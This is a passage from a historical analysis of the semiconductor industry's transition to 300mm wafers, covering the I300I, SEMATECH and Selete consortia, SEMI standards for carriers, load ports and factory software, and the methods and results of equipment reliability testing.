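I300I's spending up to mid-1999 and Selete's whole five-year commitment total roughly $350 million, less than 4% of the $10 billion that the equipment they were testing was likely to cost. Semiconductor Digest's *I300I guides 300 mm transition* reported that suppliers were paying almost the entire cost, unlike in the earlier illustration, where the chipmakers that committed split the development bill. For their dues, I300I's members got test results, a say in the common requirements and some assurance that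 the others were still planning to move to 300mm.

### Samsung and LG leave, and SEMATECH goes international

That assurance weakened at the end of 1997, when Samsung and LG Semicon left I300I. They had accounted for 18% of the members' combined chip sales in 1995. Both blamed the Asian financial crisis, and Robertson said they had indicated they would otherwise have stayed.

The timing suggests that the size of the dues also mattered. SEMATECH was about to merge I300I into a larger organisation with a wider programme. It kept the new dues secret, but Dunn (1998), in *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH*, divided the budget of about $80 million by 15 members and got an average of $5.3 million, nearly three times the average at I300I. Even this was a tiny expense for the Samsung group, which had revenue of well over $50 billion, but Samsung also had less to lose by leaving. It had become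 a client of Selete in September 1997, which gave it access to Selete's 300mm programme but no formal say in the research. Both Korean companies were also to receive all of I300I's test results up to the end of 1997. Dunn expected LG, which had no such arrangement with Selete, to adopt 300mm wafers late.

The larger organisation was International SEMATECH, due to start work on 2 April 1998. The ten American members of SEMATECH joined, including National Semiconductor and three others that had stayed out of I300I. Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and TSMC joined too. I300I became one of its divisions, although formally International SEMATECH was I300I under a new name, according to a Federal Register notice published in 2001. Besides 300mm wafers, the programme covered standards, manufacturing methods, environmental and safety work, and above all lithography, which Dunn expected to cost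 about twice as much as I300I. In 1999 the original SEMATECH also reorganised itself into International SEMATECH.

SEMATECH had a financial motive for admitting foreign members, since its federal funding had ended in 1996 and it needed either more members or a smaller programme. I300I had shown that competitors from several continents could work together in one consortium. But former supporters in Washington objected that foreign companies would benefit from research American taxpayers had helped to fund. SEMATECH therefore required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from that research, and did not guarantee them licences to its patents. American toolmakers were also worried. Mark Melliar-Smith, SEMATECH's president, told Solid State Technology, in *SEMATECH COO hopes to go global soon* (1997), that some had seen I300I as weakening SEMATECH's commitment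 to them. He assured them that it did not, and later said that the European and Asian companies joining International SEMATECH tended to buy American equipment.

This time SEMATECH did not invite the Japanese chipmakers. Melliar-Smith denied any intention of dividing the world into two camps. Dunn thought the division had begun earlier, when the Japanese formed Selete and J300 instead of joining I300I. That is fair about Selete, but J300 was already about a year old when I300I began.

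### Did suppliers have to do everything twice?

Having two consortia could have made suppliers build two versions of each machine and prove each machine twice. The consortia largely avoided the need for two versions but only partly removed the need to prove each machine twice.

Toolmakers had feared two conflicting sets of standards. At a trade show in Japan in late 1996, they heard that J300 had informally agreed to work through SEMI's process instead of developing its own standards. Semiconductor Digest reported that many toolmakers hailed this as a breakthrough. In July 1997 I300I and J300 published joint requirements for 300mm factories, called the Global Joint Guidance. That year, at its first meeting, the World Semiconductor Council endorsed exchanges of 300mm information between I300I and both J300 and Selete.

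Cooperation on testing was slower. Murray Bullis of SEMI said suppliers would much prefer a single demonstration whose results both consortia could use, but I300I and Selete tested tools differently and had difficulty sharing results. Each put tools through two long trials, known as the marathon and the ironman, at a cost of around $1 million apiece. The consortia needed two years of discussion to reach even partial agreement on a joint ironman, and ran one in early 1998. They made more progress on common performance targets, agreeing on them for 15 types of tool by December 1997 and for 17 tools of the next linewidth generation by the following June. I300I went further with a European programme that tested tools from European suppliers, agreeing to share both costs and results.

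Suppliers did not always accept the burden of working with both I300I and Selete. Solid State Technology reported that Selete had trouble getting machines to evaluate, while more suppliers were approaching I300I than it could easily handle. By 1999 the two programmes complemented each other to some extent, and Bakashi and colleagues cited Selete's demonstrations for some types of tool that I300I had not tested.

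Repeating both trials would have added about $2 million, or at most 8%, to the $25 million or more that it cost to develop a 300mm tool. A supplier that worked with Selete might also have to leave a valuable machine in Yokohama for up to nine months and send engineers to look after it, although Selete paid for the wafers. Separate standards could have cost suppliers far more, because they would have had to maintain two designs for as long as they sold the tools.

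Japanese executives told Ham and colleagues that the equipment industry was better off with two consortia. In theory, a second group makes it less likely that everyone settles on a poor specification. That is a reasonable argument for testing tools independently, but a weaker one for setting the height of a load port, where suppliers mainly needed every customer to ask for the same height.

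## Agreeing on carriers, load ports and factory software, 1995 to 1999

Chipmakers had to agree at three levels before suppliers could build to a common requirement. First, the members of I300I agreed on their requirements, as did the Japanese companies and trade bodies in J300. The two groups then reconciled their lists. Finally, SEMI's committees, in which suppliers voted alongside chipmakers, drafted a standard and put it to a ballot.

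### From a customer's requirement to a standard

I300I's members began with 14 guidelines on how tools should receive, store and load wafers. Alexanderson (1997) explained them in *Cleaning the slate* on behalf of PRI Automation, which sold handling equipment. The guidelines covered the type of carrier, how many wafers it held, which way it faced, its door and the machinery that moved it. One required tools to comply with E15.1, SEMI's new specification for 300mm load ports, so toolmakers could see that 13 large customers would insist on the dimensions it set.

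Semiconductor Digest reported that by mid-1997 I300I and J300 had reviewed their lists together and passed the results to SEMI. Murray Bullis of SEMI told the magazine that the consortia's evaluations might settle 60–70% of a tool's specifications, and that each customer would negotiate the rest with its supplier.

According to SEMI's procedure manual (SEMI, 2026), anyone may suggest a topic for a standard, but a registered participant has to submit a proposal form that sets out the problem, the likely users, the scope, the timetable and any patents involved. Registration is free and open to people whose employers are not SEMI members. A technical committee approves the proposal and gives it to a task force, which writes a draft and may circulate it for comment. When the committee thinks the draft has enough support, SEMI puts it to a worldwide vote.

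For that vote, SEMI's regulations (2024) require at least 60% of the companies on the committee to return a ballot and at least 90% of the valid votes for and against to be in favour. Each company shares one vote with its affiliates, so a large chipmaker can't outvote a small supplier by registering more engineers. If one of a company's employees votes against the draft, the whole company counts as voting against it.

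A company that votes against a draft must give a reason, and the committee must deal with every reason at a meeting. Two-thirds of those voting there can dismiss an objection as irrelevant or unpersuasive. If more than a third find it persuasive, the committee has to change the draft or send it back, and a technical change requires another ballot. Even if the committee dismisses an objection, the company's vote still counts against the draft unless the company withdraws the objection, or the committee finds it irrelevant or rejects it by at least 90%.

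SEMI's *Ballot Report 7427* records that 77 of the 126 companies on the committee returned ballots, or 61.1%. With two fewer ballots, SEMI would have had to keep the vote open or return the draft to the committee. Seventy companies voted in favour and one against, an approval rate of 98.6%, but the committee still had to answer the objector. Eight votes against, out of the 71 valid votes, would have defeated the draft.

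These rules are recent, and the thresholds may have been different in the 1990s. Under similar rules, though, I300I's 13 members or Selete's ten could have blocked a standard that the other group wanted, and so could a modest number of suppliers. The consortia therefore had good reason to settle their differences before a ballot.

The same arithmetic helps explain why suppliers cared so much about J300's informal decision to use SEMI's process, which Semiconductor Digest reported in February 1997. J300 had a practical alternative, because its member the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA) already had its own wafer standards. Working through SEMI gave the Japanese companies a vote on the common text, and suppliers could expect a single text. SEMI's chairman, James Greed, stressed that SEMI was an international body, not an American one.

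Greed also told Semiconductor Digest that chipmakers had often been reluctant to help write standards. Now they were demanding standards quickly. He suggested that I300I and J300 copy SEMATECH's early practice of assigning people to work on proposals full-time. However, J300 had not given up its own positions, and the two groups still disagreed on the choice of carrier.

### What the joint guidance asked for

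I300I and J300 presented the results of a year's work at a trade show in California in July 1997. The 33-page *Global Joint Guidance for 300-mm Semiconductor Factories* described in general terms what the chipmakers wanted and left most of the exact dimensions to SEMI's standards.

The guidance made two carriers the priority for 1997 and 1998: the FOUP, a sealed pod with a door at the front, and the open cassette. Either could have 13 or 25 slots. The slots were to be 10mm apart, and wafers were to lie flat during transport and storage. Carriers of the same type had to be interchangeable, whichever company made them. If a tool needed a different carrier inside, for example to hold wafers during processing, the tool's supplier had to provide that carrier and the mechanism that moved wafers into it.

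The guidance allowed load ports on only one side of a tool, which lets a transport system reach a row of tools from a single aisle while technicians service them from elsewhere. To keep the aisle clear, it ruled out regularly scheduled maintenance on the delivery side. Tools also needed a second connection for an operator's screen away from the front. Myers describes a safety switch that would let only one screen control the tool at a time.

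Floor vehicles, whether automatic or pushed by a person, had to work with both carriers, while overhead transport had to work only with FOUPs. Load ports, carriers and vehicles from any mix of suppliers had to work together, so a chipmaker could buy FOUPs from one company and overhead track from another.

Most tools were to process wafers without stopping between carriers. Alexanderson cites a SEMATECH estimate that tools were effective only 30% of the time, and studies in which they stood idle up to 20% of the time because of scheduling, missing operators or a lack of wafers. With two load ports, a tool can work on one carrier while a vehicle replaces the other. The consortia thought that two ports might be enough for most tools, but that tools limiting the fab's output might need extra storage.

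The document also covered the building around the tools. It gave a common range for clean-room humidity, limits on height and weight, and requirements for surviving brief drops in voltage. Tools needed anchor points in case of earthquakes. It even defined floor space, which mattered because chipmakers wanted to compare how much room different tools took up. A tool's "cost footprint" was

A = ¼(W_f + W_s)(L_t + L_s)

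where W_f and W_s are two measurements of its width and L_t and L_s are two of its length. The formula multiplies the average width by the average length. A machine with widths of 2.0 and 2.2 metres and lengths of 3.0 and 3.4 metres would have a footprint of 2.1 × 3.2, or 6.72 square metres.

### From the overhead track into the tool

An overhead vehicle bringing 25 wafers to an etcher carries them in a FOUP built to SEMI E47.1, the mechanical specification for these pods. E47.1 fixes the external features that other equipment has to grip or support, including the top flange by which the vehicle holds the pod. Open cassettes have a separate specification, E1.9.

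After the vehicle stops above the etcher's load port, it exchanges signals with the tool to confirm that the port is ready, then lowers the pod. In 1997 Alexanderson named SEMI E23 as the protocol for communication with the transport system. Without a common protocol, a chipmaker might have to pay for custom electronics between a vehicle and a load port even if the two fitted together perfectly.

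E15.1 fixes the dimensions of the load port. It covers the port's height and layout and the clear space that a person or vehicle needs around it. According to SEMI, the specification is meant to give equipment a uniform physical connection to the factory and to make manual loading ergonomic.

The pod rests on three pins specified by E57, which provide the kinematic coupling that the joint guidance required. Each pin fits into a V-shaped groove under the pod and touches both walls, making six points of contact in all. A rigid object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so six contacts are just enough to fix its position. The pod therefore settles in the same place each time, even if the vehicle sets it down slightly off centre, and the robot inside the tool can find each wafer at a known position.

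A mechanism in the tool then unlocks the pod's door and draws it inside, so that the wafers pass directly into clean air. A robot removes the wafers from their slots and, after processing, can return each one to the slot it came from. The guidance reserved space inside the equipment for the door mechanism. In 1997 the mechanical standard for the front interface was still a SEMI draft, document 2502, but Asyst, a maker of pods and openers, was already building to it.

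### Instructions for the wafers

A common load port lets the tool receive the pod, but the factory's central computer, or host, still has to identify the wafers and send instructions. Ham and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to solve a similar problem in car plants, where General Motors led the development of a protocol so that manufacturers would not have to write expensive software to connect machines from different suppliers.

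Chip fabs already had a SEMI standard called the Generic Equipment Model, or GEM (E30), which gives the host computer a common way to collect data and receive alarms. For 300mm fabs, the industry built more standards on top of GEM, which together make up GEM300. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30* explains what each one covers.

| Standard | Subject | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| E87 | Carrier management | How carriers arrive at load ports, how the tool checks them and how they leave |
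| E40 | Process jobs | Which wafers get which recipe |
| E94 | Control jobs | How to group process jobs, and where wafers go afterwards |
| E90 | Substrate tracking | The location and movements of each wafer |
| E39 | Object services | A common way to create, query and edit these records |

International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative's *300 mm Operational Flowcharts and Scenarios, V. 10* (2004) traces the messages that pass between the host and a tool. Carrier management starts before the pod arrives, when the host can reserve a load port and link the pod's identity to it. Once the pod arrives, sensors check that it is present and properly seated, and the tool clamps it. The tool then scans the slots to produce a slot map, a record of which ones contain wafers. If the map does not match the host's record, the host can reject the pod before any wafer leaves it.

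Suppose the chipmaker wants one etching recipe for the wafers in slots 1 to 12 and another for those in slots 13 to 25. The host creates two process jobs, each with a list of wafers and a recipe. It then puts both into one control job, which can also specify that every wafer must return to its original slot. Control jobs wait in a queue, and the host can cancel one or move it to the front. The tool reports each wafer's movements from the pod to the chamber and back. After the last wafer returns, the tool closes the pod and the host can send a vehicle to collect the pod.

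In principle, the same method could give each of the 25 wafers its own recipe. The 2003 ITRS listed this ability, along with fully automated transport, among the efficiencies that chipmakers wanted from 300mm fabs. The software standards do not depend on wafer size, and some 200mm fabs use them too.

Software was harder to specify completely than a set of pins, whose dimensions an engineer can measure. Two programmers can read the same description of a control job and write software that behaves differently when something goes wrong. Representatives of Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, AMD and Infineon (formerly part of Siemens) contributed to flowcharts showing how their companies meant to use the standards.

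The 2004 edition also notes that E94 defined no next state for a control job that failed to start, so the contributors recommended that the job go to either "selected" or "paused". Elsewhere the chipmakers went beyond SEMI's text and asked that every tool report a change in a wafer's state, regardless of what E90 specified. A supplier could therefore implement the published standards correctly and still fail to satisfy these customers.

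PDF Solutions, which sells software for implementing GEM300, says that all 300mm fabs now require the standards and that a supplier that has implemented them can install its equipment in any of these fabs with little or no customisation. The company has an interest in making the job sound straightforward, and it acknowledges that many fabs add their own operating instructions. Even so, adapting a tool to a few extra instructions should take much less work than writing a new interface for each customer.

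### FOUP or open cassette

The chipmakers had considered several carriers before they agreed on two, but published counts differ because they refer to different things. The ten carrier systems that Ham and colleagues mention were used for 200mm wafers. An engineer at Asyst told Semiconductor Digest that there were once eight carrier options for 300mm. Solid State Technology reported that I300I and J300 had settled on two carriers "instead of four", apparently the number still under discussion. If the two slot sizes are counted separately, the guidance allowed four combinations.

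The choice between the two remaining carriers affected the whole fab. An open cassette leaves the wafers exposed, so the air throughout the room has to be very clean. A FOUP protects them between tools, but it needs a door opener at each load port and a minienvironment, a small enclosure of filtered air where the tool takes the wafers out. Japanese chipmakers had favoured open cassettes, partly because minienvironments cost more up front and it was unclear how soon they would pay for themselves.

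FOUPs would not immediately allow chipmakers to save money by running dirtier clean rooms. The Asyst engineer expected most large chipmakers to keep their rooms as clean as before, as a precaution, so a company that chose FOUPs would probably pay for both the FOUPs and the same level of cleanliness at first.

I300I and J300 resolved the disagreement by making the load port adaptable. Its basic position and pins were the same for either carrier, and the chipmaker could order a tool with or without a door opener. Neither group had to persuade the other to redesign its fabs, and the rest of the standards work could go ahead.

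Most of the cost fell on toolmakers, which had to support both versions. Yield Management Solutions (1998), a magazine from the inspection-tool maker KLA-Tencor, describes how the company responded. Its divisions had developed their own wafer handlers, and each usually offered only one configuration because more would have been too expensive. In August 1997 KLA-Tencor set up a division to build a modular handler for 300mm tools. Less than a year later it could supply versions for FOUPs and open cassettes, with loading from the front or the side. This probably cost less than developing a separate handler for every product, but KLA-Tencor still had to design and support an option that few customers might want.

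Support for open cassettes was already weakening when the guidance came out. Semiconductor Digest's *Eight Japanese IC firms plan pods for 300-mm* (1997) cited several unnamed sources who said that eight of Selete's ten members had decided to use FOUPs in their first 300mm fabs. Only NEC and Mitsubishi were reportedly staying with cassettes. Opinion had begun to shift in May, two months before the consortia announced their compromise. Kerry Kiser of Fluoroware, which made both types of carrier, said the contest was over.

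Kiser gave several reasons for the change. I300I had lobbied Japanese companies and trade associations for a common solution. Chipmakers were worried about airborne particles and about falling behind in wafer handling, and they saw that people could move FOUPs easily if the automation failed. A supply agreement between Fluoroware and Daifuku, a Japanese maker of handling equipment, also gave them a domestic source of FOUPs, which had previously come mainly from German and American suppliers. Kiser had a commercial interest in the new market, but his explanation is plausible, since the Japanese companies had already hesitated to depend on a consortium in Texas.

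Suppliers could not ignore the two holdouts, NEC and Mitsubishi. NEC was the world's second-largest chipmaker in 1995, and according to the sales figures in Ham and colleagues, the two firms accounted for almost a third of the combined chip sales of Selete's members and about 14% of those of Selete and I300I together. The shift reduced the pressure to build tools that accepted both carriers, but did not remove it. In September 2000, *Evaluation methodology for 300mm wafer carrier performance* (Niebeling, 2000) described the FOUP as the carrier of choice for 300mm.

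A chipmaker that stayed with cassettes would also have risked higher clean-room costs, because the guidance did not require overhead transport to handle them. Alexanderson estimated that overhead systems could make the bays between rows of tools up to four feet narrower than floor vehicles could. In a 60-foot bay, that would save 240 square feet. At his typical figure of $1,000 to $2,000 per square foot of clean room, a fab that used floor vehicles could spend $240,000 to $480,000 more on each such bay. Alexanderson's employer sold automation, so four feet is best treated as an upper limit.

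### Lots of 13 or 25 wafers

Chipmakers also disagreed about how many wafers each carrier should hold. A carrier typically holds one lot, a group of wafers processed as a unit. Smaller lots can move through the fab faster because each wafer spends less time waiting for the others. But they require more trips, and Solid State Technology notes that the transport system then has to be faster and more reliable.

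Smaller carriers shorten the time a lot spends at each tool but require more trips between tools. Suppose a tool processes one wafer at a time and takes one minute for each. A lot of 25 stays at the tool for 25 minutes and a lot of 13 for 13 minutes. Over 300 such steps, the smaller lot saves 3,600 minutes, or two and a half days. But moving 1,000 wafers to the next tool takes 77 carriers of 13, compared with 40 of 25, so the vehicles make nearly twice as many trips. In real fabs, furnaces process many wafers at once and lots wait in queues, so the actual saving could be much smaller.

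The best carrier size depends on the fab. A company that makes small quantities of many different chips may often have too few wafers of one type to fill a 25-wafer carrier, while one that makes large quantities of the same memory chip has less use for small lots and more reason to save trips. Another argument for the smaller carrier is that holding 12 fewer wafers makes it about 1.5 kilograms lighter. Alexanderson expected a full 300mm carrier to weigh as much as 20 pounds, or about nine kilograms.

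I300I and J300 accepted both carrier sizes and asked suppliers to design tools that customers could configure for either at reasonable cost. The mechanical change was fairly small. With slots 10mm apart, the top wafer sits 240mm above the bottom one in a 25-slot carrier and 120mm above it in a 13-slot carrier, so a robot that can reach every slot in the larger carrier has enough vertical travel for the smaller one.

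Storage was more of a problem. Some members of I300I wanted each tool to hold an hour's supply of wafers, while others thought a single lot was enough. A tool that processes 60 wafers an hour needs three full carriers of 25 to last an hour, or five of 13. Its supplier would have to provide more positions for the smaller carriers, even though they held fewer wafers in total. Carrier makers had to develop and test two sizes when they had sold few of either.

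In 1998 Motorola and Siemens were preparing their joint pilot line in Dresden. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor300 attacks 300-mm challenges* (1998), the first tools were set up for 25-wafer FOUPs, but no mature pod of that size was on sale. The 13-wafer version had been available for a year or two and had gone through several revisions. The managers planned to start with lots of 25, switch to 13 for a time, and then probably return to 25 for pilot production.

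They also wanted to compare the two sizes statistically, which the line's general manager, Peter Kucher, described as part of its mandate. The industry had therefore asked suppliers to support both sizes before it had tested them in a working 300mm fab. Supporting both was expensive, but choosing one in 1997 would have meant relying on models and the experience of 200mm fabs.

### What the standards left open

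By July 1997 the consortia had made the most progress on carriers and load ports. They still had to agree on much of the factory software and on safety and environmental requirements. SEMI and JEIDA also had different standards for the shape of the wafer's edge and for the laser marks that identify it. The clean-room temperature range was not quite settled either. The guidance gave 21–24°C, with a note that J300 wanted 22–24°C.

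Randy Goodall of I300I told Solid State Technology that task forces from the two groups would use the guidance to prepare a set of proposed standards by December. The complete programme was still unfinished in July 1999, when Bakashi and colleagues reported that SEMI had published 76% of the standards that I300I endorsed and was working on another 11%. By then I300I had also issued nearly 1,000 pages of its own guidelines, including performance targets and test methods.

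Suppliers could not wait for the final standards, because chipmakers wanted tools for their pilot lines. But a company that built to a draft might have to redesign its equipment after the next ballot. Asyst took this risk with the front interface. Its engineer still welcomed the guidelines because they had reduced the number of carriers he had to consider. A toolmaker that did not sell carriers could have less reason to build early, since it gained little by doing so and might have to rebuild machines it had already tested.

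Revisions continued after SEMI published the standards. Greed had suggested in early 1997 that SEMI might need to revise 300mm standards every three years instead of every five. By April 2000, I300I and J300 had reached the fifth release of their joint software guidance. The 2004 flowcharts list more than 100 changes since the previous version, from December 2000. Many corrected wording or layout, but others reflected new versions of SEMI's standards and affected how a tool should respond to the host. Suppliers had to decide whether to update the software on machines already in use, and customers who upgraded at different times might need different versions.

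How closely tools followed the final standards depended on what customers ordered. I300I's members repeatedly announced that they would demand compliant tools, but in 1998 Ham and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether they would do so. Some chipmakers might still ask for a customised, non-compliant tool if it performed a particular step better for their own products.

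## Testing every supplier's tools by one method, 1996 to 2000

A tool could meet every standard for carriers and load ports and still be too slow or unreliable for a factory. When Intel and IBM led earlier changes of wafer size, they found these problems by running the new machines in their own fabs. I300I's members wanted to find such problems before anyone built a 300mm fab, and to compare competing machines on the same terms. They adopted a common procedure, the Demonstration Test Method, which I300I issued in 1997.

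### Speed, breakdowns and cost per wafer

I300I assessed every tool on a fixed list of measures. Throughput is the number of wafers a tool processes per hour. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long it runs on average before breaking down, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long an average repair takes. A tool with an MTBF of 200 hours loses about 1% of its time to repairs if its MTTR is two hours, and about 9% if its MTTR is 20 hours.

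SEMI's standard E10 defines both averages. Without a shared definition, one supplier might count a two-minute stop as a failure while another ignored it. *SEMI E10-96* (Trio, 1997) called the standard's latest revision a "common language" for suppliers and their customers.

The list also covered the tool's price, scheduled maintenance, floor space and consumables. Cost of ownership combines most of these measures into a cost per wafer. Dhudshia, who had spent three years at SEMATECH on loan from Texas Instruments, gives the basic formula in *Hi-Tech Equipment Reliability* (2008).

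Cost per good wafer = (F + O + Y) / N

F is the year's share of fixed costs such as the purchase price, O is the operating cost, Y is the value of the wafers the tool spoils and N is the number of good wafers it produces. In Dhudshia's example, a tool costs $1 million and lasts five years. It processes 20 wafers an hour, runs for 75% of the hours in a year and spoils 2% of its wafers, so N is 20 × 8,760 × 0.75 × 0.98, or 128,772.

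| Cost in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase price, spread over five years | $200,000 |
| Operation | $800,000 |
| Maintenance and repair | $66,260 |
| Spoiled wafers | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,316,260 |

Dividing the total by N gives a cost of $10.22 for one pass through one tool, and a wafer needs hundreds of these steps. Doubling the purchase price would raise the cost to $11.77. Halving the throughput, with the same operating costs, would raise it to about $18.50, so a slow tool can cost more per pass than a faster one with a higher purchase price.

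### From the checklist to the marathon

A demonstration began with an equipment maturity assessment, in which I300I went through an exhaustive checklist to decide how much testing the tool was ready for. An early prototype, or alpha tool, might justify only a short trial, while a beta tool, close to the version the supplier meant to sell, could go on to a long one. I300I used the results to set the demonstration's targets and decide how many wafers and hours to use. Bakashi and colleagues also valued the assessment as a way of teaching suppliers, one at a time, what their customers required.

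One part of it, the factory integration maturity assessment, measured how well the tool would fit into an automated fab. It had more than 200 items in eight areas:

- load ports
- the interface for delivering wafers
- storage for wafers waiting at the tool
- the capabilities required of the tool
- communication with the factory's computers
- connections to the building
- environment, safety and health
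- productivity

I300I combined the answers into a single score, called a figure of merit. This made it easy to follow progress across dozens of machines, but a single score can hide a serious fault, so suppliers needed the individual answers to decide what to fix. If all the items counted equally, for instance, a tool that failed ten out of 200 would score 95%, even if one of those failures prevented vehicles from delivering pods to it.

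The longest part of a demonstration was the marathon, a trial that I300I took over from SEMATECH. It tested whether a tool that had already shown it could carry out its process could keep doing so with consistent results and few breakdowns. Most marathons at SEMATECH lasted at least 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running, according to Villacourt and Mahaney (1994) in *Designing a reliability demonstration test on a lithography expose tool*. Even over that length of time, the result depends partly on chance. If breakdowns occur at random, a tool that fails every 250 hours on average has about one chance in seven of running for 500 hours without a failure.

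Longer trials give a more certain answer, but they use more wafers and occupy engineers and the machine for longer. Villacourt and Mahaney proposed shortening them with Bayesian statistics, which combines new results with what engineers already know. Suppliers and users often had records of how similar machines had performed, and those records could replace some of the testing. I300I's method also used Bayesian analysis to shorten trials.

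NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook that the US standards agency produced with SEMATECH, works through an example. A new machine must have an MTBF of at least 500 hours, and the engineers want to be 80% confident that it does. They will allow two failures during the trial. With no earlier evidence, they would have to run the machine for 2,140 hours. But they already think that an MTBF of about 600 hours is likely, and they are very confident that it is above 250. In the calculation, these beliefs carry the same weight as having already watched the machine for 1,522 hours and seen about 2.9 failures. The time they still need is

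T = M × g − b = 500 × 6.557 − 1,522 ≈ 1,756 hours

where M is the required MTBF and b is the 1,522 hours credited in advance. The factor g comes from a standard probability distribution, the gamma distribution, and depends on the confidence required and on the total number of failures, credited and allowed. The engineers save 384 hours, or 16 days.

Engineers could safely shorten a trial this way only if their expectations of the tool were accurate. A 300mm tool had new robots and new software, so the record of its 200mm predecessor could make it look more reliable than it was. Suppliers also had an interest in providing favourable histories. If engineers expected too much of a tool, they would stop the trial too early and might pass a tool that would have failed a longer trial.

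I300I also needed reliable instruments to measure the wafers. At the start of 1997, its support centre had just begun using a machine that measured the thickness of films on 300mm wafers. Goodall and Loiterman (1997) wrote in *Rudolph Technologies, SEMATECH collaborate on 300-mm system* that SEMATECH's money had brought the machine to market at least a year early. I300I ran separate gauge studies on measuring equipment, in which engineers typically measure the same wafers repeatedly to see how much of the variation comes from the instrument. Because new wafers were scarce, some marathons used reclaimed ones, which a specialist company had stripped and polished for reuse.

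Each demonstration ended with a report in a standard format, so a chipmaker could compare two suppliers' etchers without first working out how each supplier had produced its numbers. I300I also assessed every tool's safety and environmental compliance in detail and included the assessment in the report.

### I300I's results

Frank Robertson of I300I had expected to run 40 to 50 demonstrations in 1997 alone. From the start of that year to mid-1999, I300I completed 64, along with 12 gauge studies. It fell short partly because some suppliers delivered prototypes late. Robertson had warned before the programme started that lithography tools and machines for finding defects in patterns were behind schedule.

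I300I first tested whether tools could make circuits with features of 250 nanometres (0.25 micron), and moved on to 180 nanometres in 1998. By early 1999 it had demonstrated at least one tool for 29 of the 33 types (88%) needed to make 180nm logic chips with conventional materials. The most advanced chips were also starting to use copper wiring and low-k insulators, which reduce electrical interference between the wires. These materials required five more tool types, and I300I had demonstrated only one of them, bringing its total to 30 out of 38. Selete also ran tests, and suppliers had their own data on some of the missing types. Canon, for example, published internal test results for one of its lithography machines on its website.

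A tool type counted as covered once one tool of that type had gone through a demonstration, so the 88% does not mean that chipmakers had much choice. As late as 2000, Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research thought the lack of choice was the biggest problem for most companies building 300mm fabs, but Irwin, in *The reasonably good status of 300mm wafer-processing tools*, quotes him as saying that a complete set of tools was available.

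I300I judged 36 tools to be at beta level, and only four of them failed the marathon. Bakashi and colleagues credit the checklist with a "huge saving", because it kept immature machines out of long trials when wafers were scarce. The weakest tools never ran a marathon, however, so the 89% pass rate overstates the condition of the equipment as a whole. A tool could also pass without being ready for production, because I300I had adjusted the targets to its maturity. On a separate measure covering 47 tools, the equipment met only a little more than half of the full process targets.

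For every kind of tool except etchers, I300I set the target MTBF higher than the best 200mm machines in its members' fabs had achieved. Most of the new machines were already about as reliable as existing 200mm tools. The clearest shortfall was in chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP), which grinds the surface of the wafer flat between layers. Bakashi and colleagues name it as the only kind of tool outside the 200mm range, though they give the number as two in the caption to their chart.

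The most common causes of failure were wafer handling and software, the parts that 300mm automation had changed most and where the consortia's new requirements applied. Scores for factory integration began to rise steadily about six months after the assessments started. Going through 200 requirements with their customers' engineers showed suppliers what to change, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement the tests caused. Suppliers would have revised their prototypes anyway, and I300I had no comparison group of untested tools.

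### Selete's longer tests

Selete kept a tool for up to nine months, and I300I kept one for up to six. The main technical difference was that I300I tested single steps, called unit processes, while Selete could run short loops, in which a wafer goes through several steps that build part of a circuit. Selete's engineers then tested that part electrically. Selete had all the elements of a production line in one building. I300I did not have a full line in its clean room, which it used mainly for technical support and inspecting wafers.

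A short loop can reveal faults that a single step does not. An etcher might cut a trench of the right width but leave a residue that prevents the next layer from making good electrical contact, and measuring the width would not reveal this. Selete sent the supplier a weekly report on the results, sometimes with suggestions for improving the tool.

Selete's deeper evaluations took time. It received its first machine, a furnace, in late 1996 and planned to have about 35 tools in place by September 1997. By mid-April 1998, according to Ham and colleagues, it had finished ten evaluations and was working on about 30 more. It intended to complete 128 by the end of March 2000. Semiconductor Digest's *Japanese consortium SELETE reports on evaluation in progress* (2000) reported that it had evaluated 60 to 70 with less than two months left. Unless most of the remaining evaluations were already well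 advanced, it was going to miss the target by a wide margin. Its total was close to I300I's 64 demonstrations, although it had taken longer and employed more than twice as many people.

Selete found that most 300mm equipment matched or came close to the performance of 200mm tools, but polishers and plasma etchers still lagged in processing quality. Other unsolved problems included the speed of lithography machines, particles and metal contamination from deposition tools, and the cost of polishing consumables. The two consortia had measured different things, but both identified polishing as a weakness, so the result is less likely to be due to one group's way of testing.

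Selete summarised its results with a metrics indicator, the ratio of a tool's measured performance to the target. The average for 180nm processes passed 80% in March 2000. Paul Patruno, a former director of technology at I300I, told Irwin that both consortia's indicators were at 80–85% by the end of 1999, although the two consortia calculated them differently.

The rise from just over half to 80–85% may partly reflect a different measure, because I300I's earlier figure was based on a count of targets met. A tool that reached 90% of each of its ten targets would score zero on such a count but 90% by Selete's ratio.

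### What a test could give away

Suppliers feared that a shared laboratory would expose the small adjustments that set their machines apart. The engineers who ran the tests were on loan from chipmakers that bought from several competing suppliers, and they could also leak information when they returned.

By May 1998, half of I300I's demonstrations had taken place at suppliers' sites, with engineers from both I300I and the supplier taking part. Many of the machines in I300I's own clean room supported other demonstrations. Working at suppliers' sites suited I300I's simpler tests, because a supplier could demonstrate one step with its own machine and some measuring equipment. Selete's short loops required tools from many companies, so it could not move all its work to suppliers' plants without giving up the loops that made its tests more informative.

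Foreign suppliers took part in both programmes. Canon sent a lithography system to I300I in 1997, and leading American and European companies worked with Selete. By mid-1998, about 60% of the tools that Selete had evaluated came from Japanese firms, and slightly more than half of those that I300I had evaluated came from American firms. Secrecy could explain why both consortia worked more with nearby suppliers, but so could distance and existing business relationships.

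The consortia also avoided naming suppliers in their published results. Bakashi and colleagues gave results by type of tool and did not say who made the four machines that failed. Selete's list of faults in 2000 mentioned metal etchers and spin coaters, but not their makers. Members needed the details to decide what to buy, while the rest of the industry could learn which steps were holding up 300mm production without any particular company being embarrassed. However, outsiders had to trust the consortia's summaries.

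### Why chipmakers tested the tools again

By 2000 the consortia had published common performance targets for 40 types of tool at 130 nanometres, a step towards the single demonstration that suppliers wanted. But agreeing on targets did not make the two groups' results interchangeable, because a target for mean time between failures doesn't determine how many hours to run the machine, what process to run on it or which earlier data to count.

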